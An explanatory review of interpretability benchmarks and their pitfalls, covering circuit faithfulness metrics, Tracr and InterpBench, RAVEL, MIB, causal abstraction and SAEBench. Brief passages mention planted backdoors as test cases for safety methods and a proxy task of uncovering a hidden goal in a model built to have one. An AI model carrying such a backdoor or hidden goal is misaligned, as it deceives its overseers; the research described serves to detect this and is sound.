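# Interpretability benchmarks for measuring progress in understanding neural networks

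## What the funder asked for and why interpretability is hard to score

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes. A neural network contains a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training process adjusts until the network gives useful outputs. Engineers write the training process but not the procedure that the trained network follows. Researchers can therefore read every weight and intermediate result and still not know what any of them represents. An interpretability benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing methods meant to work out what these values represent.

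Most benchmarks come with an answer key. For interpretability, the key would be the correct account of the network's computation, and nobody has one for an ordinary network. An explanation can sound right and pass several tests but still be wrong or incomplete. This has happened even with tiny networks, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The networks had learned group operations (rules for combining elements, such as performing one rotation after another). In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm using representation theory, a branch of mathematics. In 2024 Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different algorithm. In 2025 another team showed that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a broader one that covers them.

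### Basic concepts

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. A circuit is the subset of the network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token's information separately.

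A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen concept. If it does well, the activations contain information about that concept, but the network may never use that information. Barez and colleagues add that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require a list of concepts in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent and try to work out what the inputs that activate it have in common. Even an SAE that fits well can reproduce the activations in a different way from the network, and so contain features that the network lacks.

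To learn what a network actually uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and see how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, they replace some of the network's activations on one input with those from another input.

For example, a network might receive two whole numbers and output whether their sum is even or odd. A researcher suspects that a certain group of activations records whether the first number is odd. On the input (3, 5), the network outputs "even". The researcher runs the network on (4, 5), saves the suspect activations and inserts them into the run on (3, 5). If the hypothesis is right, the output should flip to "odd", because the rest of the network now receives the signal for an even first number. But the output would also flip if those activations recorded whether the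 *sum* is odd. Inserting activations from (7, 4) instead distinguishes the two hypotheses. The output should stay "even" if the activations record whether the first number is odd, since 7 is odd like 3, but flip to "odd" if they record whether the sum is odd, since 7 + 4 is odd. A probe could not have settled this so directly, because both facts might be readable from the same activations.

### How a circuit's score depends on the test

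Interventions give researchers something to measure, but the results depend on how they intervene. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined the faithfulness tests behind several published circuits. Faithfulness is how well a proposed circuit reproduces the behaviour of the whole network. Researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. Seven earlier studies had each run this test, or a similar one, in a different way.

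The main case is the best-known circuit in any language model, which Wang and colleagues described in 2023 in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The task is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a score, its logit. Wang and colleagues took the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If $d_{\text{full}}$ is this difference in the full model and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is the difference that remains after the ablation, the circuit's score in per cent is

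$$100 \cdot \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}}$$

At 100% the isolated circuit favours the right name exactly as strongly as the full model does. Wang and colleagues reported 87%.

They had defined their circuit as a set of connections between attention heads, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left in place some connections between the circuit's heads that were not part of the circuit, so they tested a somewhat larger circuit than the one they proposed. Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, which matches how the circuit was defined, and the average score rose to close to 150%, according to their forum summary with the same title, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*. A score that far above 100% means the circuit is a poor copy of the full model, because it favours the right name about one and a half times as strongly as the model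 does.

Smaller choices also changed the score. Wang and colleagues had replaced each ablated activation with its average over prompts containing three unrelated names. Using activations from a single such prompt gave lower scores, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those specified by the circuit's definition. The order of averaging and dividing mattered too. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 100%, while dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first; dividing first produced substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores on individual prompts varied widely around all of these averages, with few near 100% and some above 10,000%.

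Miller and colleagues found similar swings in two more circuits. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and its score dropped sharply when they restricted it to the token positions in its definition. The other recalls which sport a famous player plays, and its accuracy fell to zero when they ablated with activations from another prompt instead of averages. That result is weaker evidence against the circuit than it seems, because the other prompt always named a player of a different sport, which pushed the model towards a wrong answer, and the researchers who found the circuit had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

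The choice of ablation partly defines the question being tested. Suppose a researcher wants the IOI circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing activations with their averages over prompts that all call for a name leaves that mechanism intact, so the test will never show that it is necessary. Setting activations to zero destroys the mechanism, so the circuit has to include it.

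The same ambiguity can make an answer key unreliable. Tracr is a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the algorithm is known exactly. One such model outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about token positions. Zeroing the connection removes that information and breaks the model, but swapping in activations from another input does no harm, because the position information is the same in every input. Conmy and colleagues (2023) counted the connection as part of the correct circuit when they graded three circuit-finding algorithms that rely on swaps or approximations of them, and the algorithms did fairly badly. After Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the swaps and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit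 perfectly.

One reader of the forum summary objected that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation, and the authors replied that this was the point they meant to make. If that is right, a benchmark can solve part of the problem by setting the same question and ablation for everyone, which makes scores comparable. Someone still has to choose a question worth asking. Such choices also affect which circuit researchers find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that varying several search settings at once in GPT-2 small yields many different circuits for the same IOI task, and that no method consistently gives less variable circuits.

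### The request for proposals

In February 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered money for this problem in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants had until 15 April 2025 to submit a 300-word expression of interest.

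The call covered 21 research areas in five groups. The funder starred its favourites and put a dagger next to areas where it would set a high bar. It left interpretability benchmarks, in the group on model transparency, unmarked. In the same group, it starred practical applications of white-box techniques (methods that use a model's weights or activations as well as its inputs and outputs) and put a dagger next to the design of more transparent architectures.

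Open Philanthropy explains its reasoning in the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), short for "technical AI safety request for proposals". Researchers did not agree on how to measure progress in interpretability or what evidence a claim about a model's internals needs (the guide cites Miller and colleagues, among others). Similar disputes about AI capabilities had led to good benchmarks, which gave that field a standard measure and clear targets. The funder hoped benchmarks would do the same for efforts to understand model internals.

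The funder's guide suggested two kinds of project. Applicants could argue for an intermediate goal for interpretability, on theoretical grounds or because of some practical use, and turn it into a benchmark. The guide cites its theoretical examples by surname only. "Arora" and "Huang" fit CausalGym and RAVEL, which test interventions on language models, and "Karvonen" is probably SAEBench, a set of metrics for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that the guide names elsewhere. Applicants could also build collections of networks that run a known algorithm and test whether interpretability methods can recover it, following the example of InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues.

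For networks with a built-in algorithm, Open Philanthropy also wanted realistic internal structure and realistic algorithms. InterpBench assigns each part of the algorithm to a separate component, so it gives no advantage to methods that can untangle several computations inside one component. To avoid this, the funder's guide recommends imposing as little structure as possible and leaving much of it "up to the model". The funder conceded that nobody knows which algorithms real networks run, but suggested training one model to carry out many algorithms at the same time.

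These wishes are sensible, but they conflict with the reason for building such networks, which is that the builder knows the answer because they specified it. As training determines more of the structure, the network becomes more like a real one, but it also becomes harder to be sure that it runs the algorithm in the way the answer key assumes.

The entry does not discuss model diffing, which means comparing two related models, usually before and after finetuning, to find what changed. The closest material in the guide is in a different area, on backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour that researchers plant on purpose. There Open Philanthropy likened planted backdoors to a "challenge trial" for safety methods. It gave lower priority to telling a backdoored model from a clean one because this is difficult.

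The guide's advice on how researchers should use benchmarks is also in tension with itself. For work on finding features, Open Philanthropy asked applicants to compare new techniques with existing ones on whichever parts of SAEBench suit them. It also warned against "hill-climbing", meaning small changes to an existing technique that raise an established score, and said it would rather fund larger departures. Researchers can follow both pieces of advice by developing a technique without designing it for the benchmark, then running the benchmark at the end. But the funder wanted benchmarks partly because they set targets, and people are tempted to optimise for a target whether or not the score tracks understanding.

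One way to lower that risk is to base the test on a task people want done. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains an interpretability team's change of strategy and recommends proxy tasks that provide empirical feedback and stop researchers from fooling themselves. Its examples include finding the hidden goal of a model that researchers built to have one, and predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team adopted this approach after it and others had made disappointing progress towards more ambitious kinds of understanding.

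### The state of evaluation in November 2026

By November 2026 several of the benchmarks the funder had in mind were in use, but the field still lacked agreed standards. In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that interpretability methods still use incompatible metrics. Researchers judge SAEs by how accurately and sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by faithfulness, and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change a model's behaviour) by how far the behaviour moves. All three can be used to steer a model, but without a shared metric, users have little basis for choosing among them. Barez and colleagues also criticise hand-picked examples, missing comparisons with simple baselines, results that vary with seemingly irrelevant settings, and persuasive explanations that nobody has checked against the model's computation.

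Its remedy is to score every method on five dimensions: whether it credits the right components, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, how stable its findings are, whether the components it identifies cause the behaviour, and whether people can use the explanation. The survey lists RAVEL, SAEBench and two newer suites, MIB and AxBench, only under the causal dimension. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds for success may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. They say that turning these dimensions into shared benchmarks is unfinished work. They call evaluation methodology and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems, and they do not settle whether a mechanistic explanation can have an objective ground truth.

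## Testing explanations by intervening on the network

One way to know the correct explanation of a network in advance is to write the algorithm first and then build a network that runs it. The resulting networks are small and artificial. Benchmarks on ordinary language models have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they test whether a proposed explanation correctly predicts the effects of changing the activations.

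### Networks with a known algorithm

Tracr, the compiler behind the disputed answer key that Miller and colleagues corrected, is the least realistic of these tools and the easiest to check. In Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, the input is a program in RASP, a small language for the operations a transformer can perform. Some RASP operations act on each token separately, as an MLP does. Others select tokens and average a value over them, as an attention head does. The program that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x takes three lines:

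```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages `is_x` over the selected positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr turns the program into a graph of operations and lists the values that each operation can produce. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head and assigns these to layers. It then gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and fills in the weight matrices. For this program the residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds the result. An MLP writes 1 into the `is_x` dimension wherever the token is x. In the next layer, an attention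 head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and writes the average of their `is_x` values into the result dimension. The network also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end that do nothing, because Tracr always pairs each attention layer with an MLP.

Training is unlikely to produce a network like the ones Tracr compiles. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. A circuit-finding method could do well on Tracr networks just by keeping whatever isn't zero. Lindner and colleagues made the variables overlap by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but the components that did nothing before compression still do nothing after it.

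Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept the known algorithms but trained new networks to run them. They decide in advance which attention head or MLP should carry out each step, and leave some heads without a step. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base $b$ and a source $s$. Write $N$ for the network, $H$ for the algorithm and $y_b$ for the correct output on $b$. A subscript $V \leftarrow s$ means that someone has replaced $V$ with its value on $s$. The training method, strict interchange intervention training, has three loss terms:

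$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{interchange}} &= \text{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
L_{\text{strict}} &= \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big)\\
L_{\text{behaviour}} &= \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first term, $V$ is a step of the algorithm and $\Pi(V)$ is the component assigned to it. Swapping the component must change the network's output exactly as swapping the step changes the algorithm's. In the second term, $U$ is a component with no assigned step, and swapping it must leave the output correct. Under the third term, the network must give the correct output when nobody intervenes.

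The strict term is the new one, and a small example shows why it is needed. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$ in one component and has two spare components. These could compute $x$ and $-x$, which cancel when the network adds the three values. On $x = 1$ the network outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Replacing the main component's value with its value for $x = 4$ gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, also correct. But doing the same to the first spare component gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so that component affects the output even though the answer key leaves it out. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the strict term, components outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

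InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they passed every interchange test on validation data. They plotted the weights of one of these networks, and the distribution was close to that of an ordinarily trained network. Which components appear to matter still depends on the ablation method. Replacing the activations of components outside the circuit with activations from another input or an average has almost no effect, but setting them to zero has a large effect in some networks. This is because the strict term in the training loss lets these components contribute a constant, which zeroing removes.

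Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five circuit-finding methods. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose replacement hardly changes the result. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and a variant learns which connections to keep. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, and EAP-IG improves the estimate by using gradients at several points. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

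ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing on connections was a close third. Subnetwork probing on whole components did clearly worse than ACDC, although an earlier comparison on a few tasks had found the two about equal. Plain EAP did poorly. The way the networks were made may explain part of this ranking. Their gradients were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to a perfect score. This would put methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage, though it did not seem to hurt EAP-IG.

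Each step has its own head or MLP, so the ability to separate several computations within one component doesn't help a method here. Gupta and colleagues suggest assigning steps to directions within a component and training each network on many circuits. They did not test SAEs, because a small network with one task has too few features for the test to be informative.

### Changing one fact and leaving the rest

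Language models mix different kinds of information within a component. When Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 7B reads the word "Paris", its activations at that word encode the city's country, language, continent, time zone and coordinates. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of the activations that holds just one of these attributes. To test a method on the country attribute, it replaces the part that the method identified with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. If the method has isolated the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

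The Cause score is the share of tests in which the chosen attribute takes the other entity's value, here Japan. The Isolation score (Iso) is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score, Disentangle, is the mean of the two:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The strongest methods in the comparison build on distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a feature along any direction instead of among single dimensions. Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and it stores a city's country in their sum and its language in their difference. Paris is (2, 0), with sum 2 and difference 2. Tokyo is (1, 3), with sum 4 and difference −2. Copying either dimension from Tokyo to Paris changes both the sum and the difference. DAS can replace only the part along the direction (1, 1),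 which gives (3, 1). This changes the sum to Tokyo's value of 4, and so the country, but leaves the difference at 2, so the language stays the same.

In a real model nobody knows the right directions, so DAS learns them. If the rows of $W$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, an intervention turns the base activations $h_b$ into

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b - W^\top W h_b + W^\top W h_s$$

where $h_s$ are the activations on the source input. Training adjusts $W$, while the model's own weights stay fixed, until this replacement makes the model give the answer expected after the change. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added a version, multi-task DAS, that also trains the other attributes to stay put. For the country feature, on cities that the methods had not seen in training, the scores in per cent were:

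| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 57.0 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 74.2 |

Ordinary DAS moves Paris to Japan most often, but usually takes other facts along. Multi-task DAS moves it less often and much more cleanly.

Across all five kinds of entity, the SAE averaged 48.6% on unseen entities, compared with 56.5% for DAS and 60.1% for multi-task DAS. The SAE's average is about what a method that changes nothing would get, since such a method scores nearly 100% on Iso and about 0% on Cause, or close to 50% overall. The SAE's language feature has similar scores, with 91.8% on Iso and 5.0% on Cause.

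The comparison gives DAS an advantage, however, because DAS trained on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, while the SAE learned its latents without labels and a classifier chose among them afterwards. An SAE also reproduces activations imperfectly, so each intervention adds some reconstruction error. The result does show that DAS is the better tool for someone who knows which attribute they want and has labelled examples. It is weaker evidence about how well SAEs find features nobody has thought of.

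It is also unclear what a perfect method would score. Every supervised method had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, which suggests that the model itself links the attributes in each pair. A city's country also determines its continent. If the model infers continent from country, a faithful intervention that moves Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, but RAVEL would count that as a failure. Huang and colleagues accept that full separation may be impossible for some pairs.

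### Comparing methods across tasks and models

RAVEL's main results come from a single language model. In *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compare methods on five models: GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small network with a known IOI circuit, which they trained in the style of InterpBench. The four shared tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. MIB fixes the replacement input for every example, so everyone's scores measure the same thing. Part of the test data is private, and researchers upload their results to a public leaderboard.

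One track scores circuits. For a circuit $C$, let $m(C)$ be the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer that the replacement input would call for, with everything outside the circuit swapped. Faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component swapped. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model. A method has to supply circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's connections that the circuit keeps. MIB then computes two scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

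$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

A high CPR is good, and so is a low CMD. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1 and CMD is 0.5. Circuits that matched the model at every size would also have a CPR of 1, but their CMD would be 0.

Mueller and colleagues separated CPR from CMD because researchers had used faithfulness for two purposes. CPR is for finding components that help with a task, and CMD is for explaining the whole mechanism, including parts that push towards wrong answers. CPR has no upper limit, so circuits that exaggerate the model's behaviour score higher. One method reached 3.20 for IOI on Gemma, meaning its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the model did. Both scores also give little weight to small circuits, which people are most likely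 to understand, because circuits with less than a tenth of the connections make up only a tenth of the range of sizes.

The version of EAP-IG that takes gradients at points between the two inputs did best on average on both scores. Surprisingly, it often beat exact patching, which swaps each connection and measures the effect that EAP-IG only estimates. Exact patching had the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.49 on Qwen, where random circuits scored 0.72. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, and removing many together can have a different effect.

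These rankings agree only partly with results on the network whose circuit is known. On that network, the winning version of EAP-IG had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below plain EAP at 0.73, while another version of EAP-IG reached 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random circuits at 0.44. One network is weak evidence, but the results suggest that a method can find circuits that behave like the model without being the best at finding the right connections.

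The other track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable. For example, one hypothesis about addition is that the model stores whether to carry the one. On 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and on 30 + 47 it is 0. If a method has correctly located this variable, then inserting its value from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such tests in which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. This track also includes the city questions from RAVEL.

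DAS scored highest overall on this track. It averaged 77% across layers at locating the position of the right answer in Llama's colour questions, compared with 66% for choosing the best single dimensions of the activations, 58% for choosing SAE latents, and 46% for swapping the whole vector. DAS again had an advantage because it learns its features from the hypothesis. The comparison between SAE latents and plain dimensions is fairer, because the same supervised procedure chose from both, and on most tasks the latents did no better. No method convincingly found the carry variable when the models were adding. Scores were at chance on Gemma, and DAS averaged 54% on Llama. The models may add without a carry variable, or they may store it in a form that these methods cannot find.

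Later that year the BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open contest, which drew ten methods from four teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, found no overall winner for circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of four existing methods and got the strongest CPR results, including 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2 small, where EAP-IG scored 1.85. Nikankin and colleagues, a team that included two of the organisers, discarded connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative across samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. But there was little room to improve CMD on the easier tasks. For IOI on GPT-2 small, they scored 0.02 against 0.03 for EAP-IG. On Llama's colour questions they did much worse than EAP-IG, scoring 0.45 against 0.14.

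The gains for variables were larger. Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team in that track, added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama, the average score for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%, and for its continent from 75% to at least 83%. The one variant they entered for the carry scored only 53%, about the same as ordinary DAS.

### When the mapping does the work

Arad and colleagues warn that these gains may not reflect the model, because a flexible method could learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding where the model stores it. They ask for further checks. The more elaborate of the two variants uses its extra network only during training, which may limit the problem.

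The tests on variables rely on causal abstraction. Under this definition, a network implements an algorithm if some mapping links its activations to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. DAS uses a linear mapping, essentially a rotation, but the definition doesn't require one. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if any reversible mapping is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

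Two of those assumptions explain most of the result. The first is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and the second is that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and choose activations that make the network output it. The network's agreement with the algorithm is therefore not evidence of how the network normally works.

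This happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested an IOI algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They used a small neural network as the mapping and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on held-out examples in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Another experiment used a small network that compares pairs of vectors. Linear mappings worked much less well in its third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. That difference disappeared with non-linear mappings.

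The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so a demanding test set offers some protection. MIB's private IOI examples, for instance, use names that don't appear in the public data.

The more direct reply is to restrict the mapping. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to linear mappings, which covers DAS as RAVEL and MIB originally tested it. But MIB's rules also allow non-linear mappings, so its leaderboard can mix scores that mean different things. Allowing only linear mappings would fix that, but the benchmark would then miss information that models store non-linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some this way. The carry may be one example. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

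Even linear methods have sometimes scored above chance on random networks, so it would make sense to also run every method on an untrained copy of the model and report both scores. Tracr and InterpBench avoid this problem in circuit tests because their builders decide in advance what each component does.

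## Scoring sparse autoencoders and checking the scores

RAVEL and MIB test whether an SAE has latents for a few attributes chosen in advance. But an SAE has thousands of latents, and for most of them nobody knows which concept to test. People who design SAEs have therefore relied mainly on proxy metrics that are easy to compute, usually ones taken from the SAE's training objective.

Given activations $x$, a basic SAE computes

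$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The vector $h$ holds one value per latent. ReLU turns negative values into zeros, which makes those latents inactive. The first step, the encoder, determines which latents are active and how strongly. The second, the decoder, adds up their directions, which are the columns of $W_D$, to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

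$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much sparsity matters. This sum stands in for L0, the average number of active latents, which is harder to optimise directly.

Researchers then compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0. One common measure is loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

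$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Each $H$ is the language model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H_0$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero, and $H^*$ is the loss after replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction. If these losses are 2, 10 and 2.4, the SAE recovers (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 95% of the loss.

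An SAE can score well even if its latents don't mean anything. For example, an SAE of unlimited size could have a separate latent for every possible activation vector, and it would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 without explaining anything.

Real SAEs have a milder problem called feature absorption. Suppose one latent is active on words that start with S and another on the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the "short" latent's direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the first latent can stay off and the reconstruction is just as good. The training objective favours this arrangement because it uses one fewer active latent. The result is a latent that seems to mean "starts with S" but is inactive on a few arbitrary words that start with S.

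### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs to compare seven architectures. Most were trained on Gemma 2 2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M and have about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. The architectures range from the basic ReLU design to variants such as TopK, which replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. SAEBench scores each SAE on eight metrics in four groups: reconstruction (loss recovered), interpretability (an automated test), concept detection (sparse probing and feature absorption) and feature disentanglement (RAVEL, unlearning, SCR and TPP).

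Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as a text being in French. It picks the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a probe on those latents alone. Karvonen and colleagues focus on $k = 1$, since a concept with its own latent is easiest for people to use. They use 35 probing tasks from five datasets.

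The absorption metric uses the first letters of words. For each letter, a probe on the model's activations gives a reference direction. If the main "starts with S" latents contribute 3 units along the S direction on some word and other latents contribute 1, the absorption on that word is 1/4. The score is 1 minus the average absorption over words, so higher is better.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contains only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The test then sets the latents most related to gender to zero and measures accuracy on a balanced set of people:

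$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession alone. If these are 60%, 74% and 95%, the ablation closes 14 points of the 35-point gap between the biased classifier and the oracle, so the score is 0.4.

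Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes and needs no biased data. It trains one probe per class, such as one for each of five professions, and zeroes the latents most relevant to one class. If the accountant probe loses 25 points of accuracy and the other probes lose 5 on average, the score is 0.20. SCR and TPP both depend on how many latents the test zeroes, and Karvonen and colleagues focus on results with 20.

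The other two metrics, automated interpretability and unlearning, are simpler. For automated interpretability, a language model describes what a latent responds to and uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent. Unlearning measures how much suppressing some latents lowers the studied model's score on questions about dangerous biology, provided the model stays at least 99% accurate on unrelated questions it could already answer.

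At typical values of L0, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP), although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK SAEs. Their latents come in nested groups, for example the first 2,000, the first 8,000 and all 32,000, and training requires each group to reconstruct the activations without the later latents. This should discourage absorption, because if the latent for "short" is in a later group, the first group still needs its "starts with S" latent to be active on that word. For most other architectures, absorption and SCR got worse as the dictionary grew.

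Karvonen and colleagues report that the advantage is clearest in the largest dictionaries and that the SCR result did not carry over to Pythia-160M. In the March 2025 update of their online summary, *SAEBench* (2024), they call Matryoshka SAEs only "near best" on sparse probing, where all the architectures scored within a narrow range. They also caution that the supervised metrics need labelled concepts and so test only a small share of each SAE's latents. They do not combine the eight metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

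### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

One way to check a metric is to test whether SAEs that should score poorly actually do. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with random weights. These did clearly worse than SAEs from the trained model on sparse probing and SCR, but better on TPP. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from the TPP result, because probes on the random model start with lower accuracy and TPP measures changes from that starting accuracy.

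Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their frozen-decoder baseline, the latents' directions are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts the decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active. In the soft-frozen-decoder baseline, the decoder also learns, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

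The best baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues report baseline and SAE scores of 0.87 and 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing, which is SAEBench's version of RAVEL. They conclude that good scores on these metrics do not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

However, the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. These are the results for one architecture, BatchTopK, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

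| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on both tasks. The frozen decoder's probing score is less surprising given that sparse probing never uses the decoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled a trained SAE's decoder so that each latent had another latent's direction. The scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability barely changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. The frozen encoder is the fairer baseline for probing, and the trained SAE clearly beats it.

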